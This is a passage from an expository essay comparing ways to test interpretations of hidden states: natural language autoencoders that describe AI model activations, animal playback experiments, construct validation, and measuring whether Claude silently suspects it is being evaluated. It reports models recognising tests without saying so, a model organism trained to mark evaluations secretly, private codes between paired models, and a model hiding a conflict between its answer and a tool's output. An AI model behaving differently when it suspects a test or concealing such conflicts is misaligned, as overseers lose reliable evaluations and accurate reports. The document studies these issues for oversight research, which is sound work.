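If b is 1, n is large, observations cost 1/2,400 as much as experiments and the observers have a quarter of the budget, the extra loss is at most about 0.05. But "loss" means whatever score the researchers chose to minimise. If they chose the shuffle test, the theorem guarantees a translator whose output is nearly as well ordered as possible, but its translations could still be wrong. The paper also lists cases where experiments may be especially valuable, including fine distinctions and questions about what would have happened in other circumstances.

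### How an NLA learns to describe activations

A single activation has no turns to shuffle, but an NLA allows a different check. Its second model, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the description, and it can do this well only if the description contains information about the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the preliminary training on summaries the warm start. They cut passages at random points and record the activation at the last token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. Claude Opus 4.5 sees the passage, but not the activation, and lists the features that a model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. At this stage, the verbalizer learns from another model's guesses about what a reader of the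 text would have in mind.

The main training then repeats the following steps:

1. The researchers draw a batch of activations and scale each activation h to length 1.
2. The verbalizer writes a description z of each activation, or several for comparison.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the subject model cut off at the layer under study, reads z and outputs a rebuilt activation ĥ.
4. The training program measures the squared distance between h and ĥ.
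5. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce that distance.
6. It adjusts the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, making descriptions that led to small distances more likely. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its earlier way of writing.

The quantity that both models are trained to reduce is the average squared distance:

L = E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² ]

The researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

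FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always output the average would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70. FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training. It grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain took longer. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

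FVE compares lists of numbers, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true. Nothing in L measures whether a description is true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while FVE kept rising. The warm start and the penalty on drifting keep the descriptions in English.

The two models could still use a private code inside readable sentences. The team tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

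### Which claims are more likely to be true

Readable descriptions can still be false. The team had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each description's claims against the text, and a substantial share of the claims were false. That share did not fall during training. The descriptions were more reliable about themes than about details.

The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims made at the final token were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier ones. But neighbouring activations have much in common, and the same verbalizer describes all of them, so ten mentions are far from ten independent observations. The NLA that often produced "book" regardless of the secret word could easily have done so at several tokens in a row. A repeated claim is more convincing if the NLA rarely makes it about other texts.

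The reconstructor might help sort true claims from false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. But results for individual texts were noisy, and the team concluded that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

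### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the weakness lies in the training objective, not just in the noise. They imagine an NLA reporting that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state represents the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of the report helps the reconstructor locate the activation. The second part explains what the state does, but it may add nothing to the reconstruction, in which case deleting it would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed activation.

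Šekrst and Geld accept that an explanation can affect the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description, the rebuilt activation moved far enough to be useful for steering the model. Šekrst and Geld answer that the word can raise the score by pointing to the right region, whether or not it describes the state's role correctly. They interpret the deletion results the same way, since false claims close to the subject of the text helped more than distant ones. The deleted claims were all about the text, so the experiment did not test any explanation of what a state does.

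The argument does not show how often a false description reconstructs a state well, since a description that gets the state's role right might usually reconstruct it better too. One experiment suggests that reconstruction can be good even when the description is almost entirely false. As Denamganaï recounts, Zhang and Turner warm-started an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately implausible claims. After the main training, it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard version. A judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version. The main training had lowered the standard version's figure from 21%.

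### One false claim at a time

Denamganaï tested the distinction directly, using a released NLA for the same Qwen model and 40 real conversations. The experiment separates identification, the ability to tell which activation a description belongs to, from discrimination, the ability to tell true from false descriptions of the same activation. Someone overseeing a model needs discrimination, because they already know which conversation they are looking at.

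Denamganaï used the reconstructor in place of a human reader. It turned each candidate description into an activation, and the score was that activation's cosine similarity to the real one. This favours the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and because a human reader never sees the real activation.

The earlier results fit this distinction. In the identification test, the original description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. In the discrimination test, it beat versions with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. One such version changed "trademark" to "copyright" and kept the other eight claims. The 95% interval for discrimination runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, which is compatible with guessing.

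The geometry explains why. The table shows how much each change increased the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one.

| Change to the description | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase with every claim kept | 1.78° |
| Description of another activation | 23.86° |

Even with the original descriptions, the reconstruction was about 22° away from the real activation. A false claim in nearly the same words therefore made almost no difference, while a paraphrase that kept the meaning worsened the reconstruction about 30 times as much. The edited descriptions also worked as well as the originals for picking out the correct activation from 40, with a success rate of about 95%.

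The 60.2% figure may understate what the reconstructor can do. Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original descriptions were true, but Lek and colleagues found that most claims from several released NLAs were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Where the original claim was already false, the edit replaced one false claim with another, and the reconstructor should do no better than chance. If only a quarter of the edited claims were originally true, an overall success rate of 60.2% would be consistent with about 91% on that quarter. Repeating the experiment only with claims that match the conversation would show how much the false claims affected the score.

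A larger study had similar findings to Denamganaï's without relying on that assumption. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen NLA's descriptions, replaced each with an alternative, and measured whether the reconstruction became clearly worse. It became clearly worse for only about 2% of the claims (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold). This is a lower bound, because a related control recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the reconstruction remained good after paraphrasing and became much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, so the overall gist seems to account for most of the score.

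Part of the problem is that the activations may not contain the details. Probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as they recovered the gist. A faithful verbalizer would leave such details out, but the training objective does not penalise adding them if the reconstruction is unchanged.

Dingeto also found private codes, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for with little success. The experiment used small models and stories written from a fixed template, so the right answer was always known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to rely on false wording to carry information. Replacing the reconstructor with one that had not trained with that verbalizer reduced the share of this wording that affected the reconstruction from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect. The artificial setting may explain why these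 results differ from those for the larger NLAs, but swapping in an independent reconstructor is a useful test at any scale.

### Training against false claims

The most direct remedy is to reward true claims during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing added 50 rounds of this training after the usual 500. Claude Opus 4.8 read the text up to the chosen token, along with four continuations written by the subject model, and scored each description for accuracy. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The NLA became less sensitive to injected concepts, but the researchers saw no other meaningful decline.

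Applying the same kind of reward throughout training reduced the NLA's false claims, largely by making its descriptions vague. For example, one source text announced an event held by a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards for the winner. The ordinary NLA attributed it to a student organisation at Berkeley and a club at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy throughout described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is safer but much less informative. The short final phase increased vagueness only slightly.

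This remedy does not cover the claims that matter most for oversight, those about the model's inner state, because the judge was told to ignore anything it could not check. An NLA could therefore learn to stop inventing details about the text, such as universities, and still invent motives as often as before. Greater accuracy about the text might carry over to claims about motives, but the experiment did not test that.

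In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) split the task between two models. An interpreter tries to reconstruct a short text from the activation at its end, and a separate model then answers questions using only that reconstruction. The team generated eight reconstructions for each activation, scored them on gist, detail, and matching names and numbers, and trained the interpreter to favour the better ones. It beat the strongest earlier verbalizer in their comparison by up to 17.1 percentage points on gist and 9.3 on detail. The comparison did not include an NLA, and Qwen3-32B both supplied the training scores and marked the results.

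The team also tested their interpreter on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes. It invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for three verbalizers trained to answer questions. Preference training does not explain this difference, because the rate was already 6% before that stage. But the interpreter gave the correct name only 3% of the time, so it had mainly learned to leave names out, which is better than inventing them. Preference training also lowered accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, the same as for a model given no information about the patient, and made the output more repetitive.

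Dingeto tried rewarding a verbalizer for claims that affected the reconstruction. The reward went up, but a separate audit showed no improvement, because the verbalizer had merged and rearranged sentences in ways that changed what the measure counted. Dingeto then changed the subject model instead, using a method called RECAP, which adds simple linear predictors during training and requires them to read chosen facts from the model's activations. The model learns to store those facts in a form that other probes can also read.

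With RECAP, new verbalizers stated the chosen facts in the template stories correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. The gain was smaller on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. There, the words a verbalizer reported from the preceding text were correct 44% to 46% of the time, compared with about 6% without RECAP. An independent probe was more reliable than the verbalizer. It scored a random true claim above a random false one 96.5% of the time, up from 82.3%.

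RECAP covers only facts that developers choose in advance, and they cannot add it to a finished model without further training. The benefit also fades within a few hundred steps of later training unless developers keep the predictors in place. RECAP shows only that a fact is stored. When Dingeto altered the stored content, the model's behaviour barely changed, so the model may not have been using it.

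Šekrst and Geld propose that researchers report the part of a description that identifies an activation in one field and any explanation of its role in another, marked as a hypothesis until someone tests it. They would also publish the rate of false claims about the text and treat it as the minimum error rate for claims that nobody can check. This minimum is a cautious convention, since the actual rate could be higher or lower. As a quick test of an explanation, they suggest editing it and running the reconstructor again. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the explanation. If it changes, researchers can add the difference to the model's activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

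## Playback and other interventions

Researchers can also test an interpretation by intervening and checking whether the behavior it predicts follows. If a bark means "leopard", playing it where there is no leopard should make monkeys behave as though one were near. If a model plans to end a line with "rabbit", changing the plan should change the line. The result supports the interpretation only to the extent that rival interpretations predict something else.

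The invented monkeys' bark means either "leopard" or "climb". If researchers play it to monkeys on the ground, both readings predict that they will climb, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the climbing doesn't favor either reading. But suppose a monkey already high in a tree would search the ground 80% of the time if the bark means "leopard" and 20% of the time if it means "climb". Each monkey that searches the ground then multiplies the odds of "leopard" by four, and three independent ones multiply them by 64.

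### Playing calls without their context

In playback, biologists play a recorded or synthetic call to animals and measure how they respond. *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences* describes a two-step method. Researchers first note the circumstances in which animals give each call and what the listeners do next. They then play the call without those circumstances. If the listeners still respond as predicted, the call itself must carry the information they act on. Observation alone cannot show this, because crows that flee when a neighbour calls at a hawk may have seen the hawk themselves.

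Playback sometimes contradicts the observations. In Torresian crows, it supported the proposed meanings of contact calls, begging calls and an alarm call that makes birds flee. But the crows did not approach the loudspeaker when they heard a supposed mobbing call, which should summon them to harass a predator. Either the label was wrong or crows need to see a predator before they mob it.

The method also fails when different meanings predict the same response. A 1971 study tested five call types in common crows and predicted that the birds would move towards the loudspeaker for four of them, so even if every prediction had come true, the results could not have distinguished those four meanings.

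Some calls have no visible effect when they work. Chimpanzees give a "hoo" that apparently means "stay put", and a resting chimpanzee that hears it keeps resting. Other calls work only as part of an exchange. Bonobos give one combination of calls before they travel to join another group. They sometimes leave 15 minutes later, and almost always only if that group answers. Researchers who play a single call through a loudspeaker could miss such an effect.

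A listener's response also depends on its history. In one experiment, chimpanzees heard an aggressive bark 90 minutes after a fight. They often moved away if the caller was a close companion of their opponent, but otherwise largely ignored the bark. Partly because of such difficulties, researchers have used playback to test fewer than half of the chimpanzee's call types in 65 years of study.

Julie Elie's team avoided some of these problems in the zebra finch experiments by teaching the birds a response. A finch hears a series of calls of one type. If that type is in the rewarded category, the bird gets a reward for waiting until the end. Otherwise it can interrupt and move on to the next series. Its mistakes show which calls it treats as alike, and the method works even for calls that normally produce no reaction. But it shows only which calls have similar meanings for a finch, and researchers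 need other evidence to say what any of them means.

### Name-like calls in elephants

In 2024 Mickey Pardo of Colorado State University and colleagues used machine learning and playback to test whether African savanna elephants call one another by name. According to Neme (2024), in *Elephants may call each other by name, a rare trait in nature*, they analysed 469 rumbles, deep calls partly below the range of human hearing, from 101 elephants to 117 recipients in Kenya. The elephants made these calls to contact relatives out of sight, greet others nearby or care for calves.

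The researchers trained a model to predict a call's recipient from its acoustic properties. The analysis used 437 calls from 99 callers, according to the team's account for The Conversation. The model predicted the recipient correctly for 27.5% of the calls, significantly more than by chance. But if an elephant calls mostly to one companion, the model could guess the recipient by recognising the caller's voice, without detecting any names. The team therefore compared calls made by the same elephant, and found that calls to the same recipient were more alike than calls to different recipients.

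The researchers then played recordings to 17 elephants. Each heard a call that another elephant had originally addressed to it and, on a separate day, a call that the same elephant had addressed to someone else. Because the caller was the same both times, familiarity with the voice could not explain a difference in response. On average, the elephants approached the speaker 128 seconds sooner and vocalised 87 seconds sooner when the call was meant for them, and they gave 2.3 times as many calls in reply. When a matriarch named Donatella heard a call addressed to her, she called eight times, approached the speaker and searched behind it. When she heard a call that another elephant, Frida, had made to a cousin, she called once and stayed where she was.

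Kurt Hammerschmidt, a specialist in vocal communication, soon criticised the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *African elephants address each other with name-like calls, study finds* (2024). He observed that only 3 of the 17 elephants had vocalised more, and could not see how this produced the reported significance level of 0.009. Averages can hide such a pattern because a few animals like Donatella can raise them for the whole group.

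Hammerschmidt also thought 27.5% was too low, citing a study that assigned 68.5% of coo calls to the right individual when chance was 1.49%. That comparison seems too demanding, because an animal's voice affects its whole call, whereas Pardo thinks a name may be only a small part of a rumble.

Yossi Yovel, a zoologist who also worked on the toddler study, told Neme that fewer than 500 calls was very little data for this purpose. Many recipients had only one caller in the data, and Yovel argued that a name should be shared by more than one caller. The team's results on that point were contradictory. Yovel also noted that if someone always said "hi" to one friend and "hey" to another, the algorithm would probably treat both words as names.

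The playback results are reasonable evidence that something in a rumble lets an elephant tell whether the call is meant for it, but they do not establish that it is a name. Frida might instead use a particular greeting for Donatella, or a warmer tone. Robert Barton, an evolutionary biologist, told Science Media Centre Spain that elephants could simply learn to associate certain sounds with certain individuals, without using the sounds as symbols. A better test of Yovel's objection would be to cut the supposed name out of one elephant's call, insert it into another's, and see whether the same listener still responds. The team cannot do this yet because it does not know where in the rumble the name would be.

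### Opposite predictions about a whine

Playback is more informative when the rival accounts predict opposite responses to a call. A dog that whines when its owner leaves is in an unpleasant state but also wants company. Other dogs should withdraw from the whine if they respond mainly to the caller's emotion, and approach if they respond mainly to its goal.

Faragó, Kocsis and colleagues (2026), in *Dogs' reactions to motivations and emotions in conspecific and heterospecific vocalizations*, tested this with 59 pet dogs. Each dog heard one minute of separation whines, growls over food, or sounds of play and comfort. Whines and play sounds both express a wish for company. The odds that a dog would approach were about nine times as high for these sounds as for growls (95% interval 2.6 to 36.5). Whether the caller's emotion was pleasant had no significant effect.

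A classifier like the one Lefèvre and colleagues built could therefore label every whine "unpleasant", be right about the caller, and still give a misleading idea of how listeners would react. Knowing that listeners approach doesn't settle the translation either, because "come here" and "I am lonely" are both consistent with that response.

The dogs' reasons for approaching are uncertain too. A dog might catch the caller's distress and approach to relieve its own. Faragó and colleagues reply that growls are also unpleasant but did not attract dogs in the same way. This is plausible but not decisive, because a dog could catch distress from a whine and feel threatened by a growl.

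In a second experiment, 178 other dogs heard human and chimpanzee sounds from similar situations. Neither the caller's emotion nor its motivation explained whether the dogs approached. A missing response is weak evidence that a listener has understood nothing. These dogs may still have recognised something in the sounds, since earlier studies found that dogs can distinguish emotions in human voices.

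### Whether a translator needs interaction

Yovel and the neurobiologist Oded Rechavi consider such experiments essential. Their essay *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (2023) proposes a counterpart to the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation. To meet it, a system must communicate with an animal using the animal's own signals, as ScienceAlert explains. A generative model can produce lifelike calls by learning the statistics of recordings, so lifelike calls alone are not enough.

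The essay identifies three obstacles, which Ynetnews' *Talking to animals as people fantasize* summarises:

- AI can generate new calls, but it is hard to know what context they belong to.
- Researchers need controlled experiments that measure the animal's response.
- Animals communicate mainly about a few specific kinds of relationship, which limits what a person could discuss with them.

Paradise and colleagues, who adapted the shuffle test to evaluate translators, argue that observation may be better value in the early stages of translation. Their bound on what observers lose by not experimenting follows from a simple budget. Suppose observers choose the translator that scores best on m independent observations, from a family of |F| candidates. With at least 99% probability, its loss exceeds that of the best candidate by no more than:

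√( (2 ln|F| + 10) / m )

If n experiments, each supplying b bits of information, could identify the best candidate, the family would contain 2^(bn) translators. Observers with 1/c of the experimenters' budget can afford m = n/(εc) observations, where each observation costs ε times as much as an experiment. Substituting these values and rounding 2 ln 2 up to 3/2 gives the bound stated earlier, √( εc × (3b/2 + 10/n) ).

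The result depends heavily on the resources each observation requires. The table starts with the paper's example and then increases that requirement, keeping the quarter budget and assuming one bit per experiment and many experiments.

| Cost of an observation, as a fraction of an experiment | Observations per experiment | Maximum extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2,400 | 600 | 0.05 |
| 1/600 | 150 | 0.10 |
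| 1/100 | 25 | 0.24 |
| 1/10 | 2.5 | 0.77 |

Loss runs from 0 to 1, so the guarantee in the last row is very weak. The figure of 1/2,400 is illustrative rather than measured. The theorem requires independent observations. Microphones can collect calls cheaply, but a thousand calls from one family of whales on one afternoon are far from independent. The method also assumes enough computing power to compare every candidate, which Paradise and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible.

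They call one bit per experiment generous to the experimenters, because it means every experiment rules out half the remaining candidates. Real playbacks are noisy and will often reveal less. But an experiment with eight clearly different outcomes could supply up to three bits, which would raise the bound in their example from 0.05 to about 0.09.

A more serious problem is that the theorem uses the same loss for experimenters and observers, calculated from ordinary recordings and whatever else the observers noted. In this model, an experiment can only speed up the search for the translator that scores best on those data. It cannot show that the score leaves something out. If "leopard" and "climb" fit every ordinary recording equally well, they have the same loss, and the bound holds whichever one the observers choose, even though playing the bark to a monkey in a tree could distinguish the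 two.

Paradise and colleagues accept that interaction may help with such fine distinctions, and they expect experiments to become more valuable once translators reach high accuracy, perhaps above 90%. Their argument is a good reason to start with recordings, but it does not address Yovel and Rechavi's concern about how anyone would know that a translator had understood the animals.

### Harm from playback

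The case for observation is stronger where playback hurts animals. Paradise and colleagues cite several examples:

- Male sperm whales broke off dives for food or rest and gathered together when they heard killer whales.
- Toadfish called less and had higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol after hearing dolphins.
- Song sparrows that repeatedly heard predators produced about 40% fewer young.

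Some effects of playback can last years or even a lifetime. The harm depends on the sound and the amount of exposure. Two familiar rumbles on separate days are much milder than weeks of predator sounds. But nobody can be sure of the harm in advance when an experiment is meant to find out what a call means.

Playback can also create the behaviour researchers want to measure. When researchers played friendly calls to marmosets every day, the groups became more affectionate for a time. A biologist who began observing them during that period could have mistaken the effect for the animals' usual behaviour.

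### Editing what a model represents

Researchers can intervene more precisely in a language model, because they can change one activation and leave everything else alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this by editing an NLA's descriptions. The reconstructor turns the original description and the edited one into activations, and subtracting the first from the second gives a vector Δ. The researchers then add this vector to the model's own activation h while it works:

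new activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength. At 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the original activation.

They tried this on the couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". They edited the NLA's description at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout, then steered Claude Opus 4.6 at that one token with the difference between the original and edited descriptions. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. But only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some of the text was incoherent, as in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

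This suggests that the activation influences the ending. But the edited description contained both new words, so the vector may have pushed the model towards writing "mouse" whatever it had planned. Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the steering overrode the rhyme rather than giving the model another way to complete it. Adding the same vector when the model is not writing a poem would show how much of the effect comes from making the word more likely in any context.

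The team's other experiment used the test in which Claude was asked for an odd number but gave even ones when its instructions revealed a reward for them. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description at the final character of the reward formula. They averaged the resulting vectors from five descriptions, added the average at that character, and repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector had a smaller effect. The model still answered with a number every time, so the steering had not simply made it incoherent.

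This is stronger evidence because the edit did not introduce the answer the researchers were looking for. A vector that only promoted the new word would make the model write about penalties. The model has to use the information to get from a penalty on even numbers to an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief that came before the model's choice of number.

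The vector may instead have merely erased the information about the reward, in which case the model would also go back to giving odd numbers, as the user had asked. A random vector does not control for this, because it is unlikely to erase that information. Asking the model for any whole number would be a better test. It should still favour odd numbers if the vector signals that even ones are penalised, but should choose as it normally does if the vector only erases the information about the reward.

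The behaviour is also fragile. Changing the size of the reward altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the team could not reproduce the result through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment shows that an NLA's description can identify information that affects behaviour. But because the reward formula was in the prompt, the experiment does not test an account of a motive that does not appear in the text.

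The steering formula discards the original length of Δ, so an edit that barely changes the rebuilt activation can push the model as hard as one that changes it a great deal. Successful steering therefore shows that the model responds to a push in that direction, but not how much the unedited activation was already pushing it that way.

### Backup routes to the same behaviour

An intervention that has no effect can also mislead. Suppose a model stores its plan for the rhyme at both the line break and the preceding word, and writes "rabbit" if either copy is intact. Changing only the copy at the line break would have no effect, because the other copy would still produce "rabbit". A researcher might wrongly conclude that the plan described by the NLA did not exist.

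Something like this may have happened with Claude. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the whole activation at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but on Claude Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when they used the NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the plan. The team suggests that in Opus the plan may matter most at a different layer or extend over several tokens, or that the reconstructor may have rebuilt it poorly.

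A stronger intervention might override a backup copy, but it might also make the text incoherent or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Researchers can instead change each suspected copy separately, then together. If only the combined change alters the output, either copy was probably enough to produce the original output on its own.

Another option is to make the routes to an answer give different results. In one test, the team asked Opus 4.6 to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, showed that the model drew on both numbers but more strongly on its own. If the tool had worked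 properly, removing either source would probably have left the answer unchanged.

The same caution applies to changes in the prompt. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, including one that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, which supports the NLA's account. But "vodka" could still have contributed to the original response if the other cues were enough to produce Russian without it.

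Animals have backup routes too. If researchers muffled a monkey's alarm call, its neighbours might still flee because they saw it run.

### Interventions on patients

These methods are rarely available for a patient who cannot respond. Electrical stimulation of the brain can cause a movement, produce a sensation or interrupt speech, but no one can use it to replace one chosen thought with another. Implanting electrodes requires surgery, and the patient cannot consent to an operation whose purpose is to check a decoder. The patient also cannot show whether the intervention worked. If researchers used the same decoder to check for an effect, they would be relying on the system they were trying to test.

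Using the method of Monti, Owen and colleagues, researchers could swap the kinds of imagery that stand for "yes" and "no" and ask a patient the same question again. If the patient understands, the brain pattern should reverse, but an automatic reaction to the question should stay the same. This would test whether the patient was answering, but not whether a decoder's description of the patient's private thoughts was right.

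Doctors could also act on an answer. If a scan indicated pain, they could give pain relief and ask again. A change from "yes" to "no" would be encouraging, but the drug might also make the patient too drowsy to answer. The natural control would be to withhold the drug and see whether the answer stayed the same, but no doctor could justify doing that if the patient might be in pain.

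## Predicting how an unseen state should change

An inner state often has no single visible effect, but researchers can still predict what should raise or lower it and check whether their measure changes as predicted. Psychologists worked out the logic of this method for personality tests, because nobody has an independent record of how anxious a person is.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called the method construct validation. A construct is an assumed attribute of people that a test should reflect. In their invented example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition.

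Further results can show whether the scores reflect anxiety or ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and 0.55 with how much the students' thinking suffers under painful electric shocks, but have almost no relation to social class or career aims. This pattern would be explained by anxiety but not by ambition.

The predictions come from a theory of how the construct relates to other things, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network. Researchers have to state this theory clearly enough for others to reject it. Successful predictions about very different behaviours count for more than the same number about similar ones, because a single rival explanation is less likely to account for all of them.

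If a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Researchers who respond by changing the theory need new data to test the new version. Even after many successful predictions, the construct is "at best adopted", never proved correct.

A measure can become better than the standard that first justified it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers then gave far more consistent results than touch, for instance on melting points, and nobody now uses touch to correct them. But this takes a long series of checks. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to do them, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

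### Whether Claude took itself to be under evaluation

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves differently as a result. Developers usually count how often a model says it suspects a test, but a model can suspect one without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted less often, in 2.3% of cases compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

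Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their NLA to measure how often Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated without saying so. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A grading program then checked the descriptions for signs of this suspicion and flagged a transcript if it found any. Two of the researchers labeled 186 descriptions by hand, and their labels matched the grader's 97% of the time.

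They could not observe what Claude believed, so they made three predictions about what should change it.

**Evaluations should score higher than ordinary use.** The team compared 16 evaluations with transcripts from real users and from Anthropic's coding work. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. It flagged two of 50 coding transcripts (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations.

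The researchers treat that 4% as an approximate false-alarm rate. With only 50 transcripts, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

**Steering should change the score.** The team took the activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and subtracted those for a matching neutral prompt. Adding the resulting vector raised the score on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the score. This happened even on tests of general knowledge and science where Claude never mentioned an evaluation.

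**More realistic prompts should lower the score.** Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The score fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The results support only a directional link, so a score of 20% does not mean that Claude sees a 20% chance of an evaluation or suspects one a fifth of the time. The rule of one description in 50 is also arbitrary, and checking more tokens would flag more transcripts.

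On the blackmail test, the suspicion appeared in the NLA's descriptions for fewer transcripts than it did in the model's own words. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of 50 tokens could easily miss the few sentences that expressed it. Sampling doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because the NLA's descriptions showed no awareness even at tokens right next to those sentences. Either the suspicion was absent from those activations or the NLA failed to report it.

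### What else would pass the same checks

Three successful predictions are weaker evidence if a rival explanation would lead to the same predictions. The score might reflect how much the text looks like a test, or whether the model is representing the topic of testing, even if the model has no belief about its own situation. The last three rows of the table suggest further checks.

| Situation | Score if it tracks belief | Score if it tracks test-like text | Score if it tracks the topic of testing |
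|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations compared with ordinary use | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Steering with the "testing" vector | Rises | Little change | Rises |
| More realistic prompts | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| A real user pastes in an exam question as homework | Low | High | Fairly high |
| A developer wants help designing an evaluation | Low | Low | High |
| A casual request, after a notice that this is a test | High | Low | High |

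Steering changed the activations without changing the prompts, which counts against the simplest rival explanation. But the NLA may still have been responding to the topic of testing rather than to a belief, because the steering vector came from a prompt about testing and probably carried the topic along with any belief. If the activations given to the NLA still contained the vector, its description may simply reflect what the researchers had added.

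A measure of topic would also have flagged the two coding transcripts. The grader's standard blurs the distinction further, because it counted a description mentioning "MMLU-style question conventions" as a sign of awareness. MMLU is a well-known set of multiple-choice questions, and a model can recognise their style without believing that it is being tested.

A text-only control would help here too. If another model picked out the same transcripts without the activations, the NLA's output might reflect little more than the format of the prompt.

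### A model trained to mark evaluations

Donnelly and colleagues built a model that makes these possibilities easier to test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from discussing evaluations in its reasoning. The symbol then labels each response.

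The table shows how often the symbol appeared when the system prompt identified the model as a member of that family. MMLU contains exam questions, HarmBench contains harmful requests that researchers use to test safety, and WildChat contains conversations with real users.

| Added statement | MMLU | HarmBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| This is an evaluation | 99.9% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
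| This is deployment | 98.3% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| This is not an evaluation | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

With no added statement, the symbol was less common on HarmBench, a real evaluation, than in ordinary conversations. It mostly tracked whether prompts were written like exam questions. Across 3,176 prompts, it appeared more often where the original Qwen model had remarked that a prompt looked like a test question (correlation 0.42), and slightly less often where Qwen had remarked that a request seemed intended as an evaluation (−0.09). A measure can therefore separate exam-style evaluations from ordinary use very well and still miss most safety tests.

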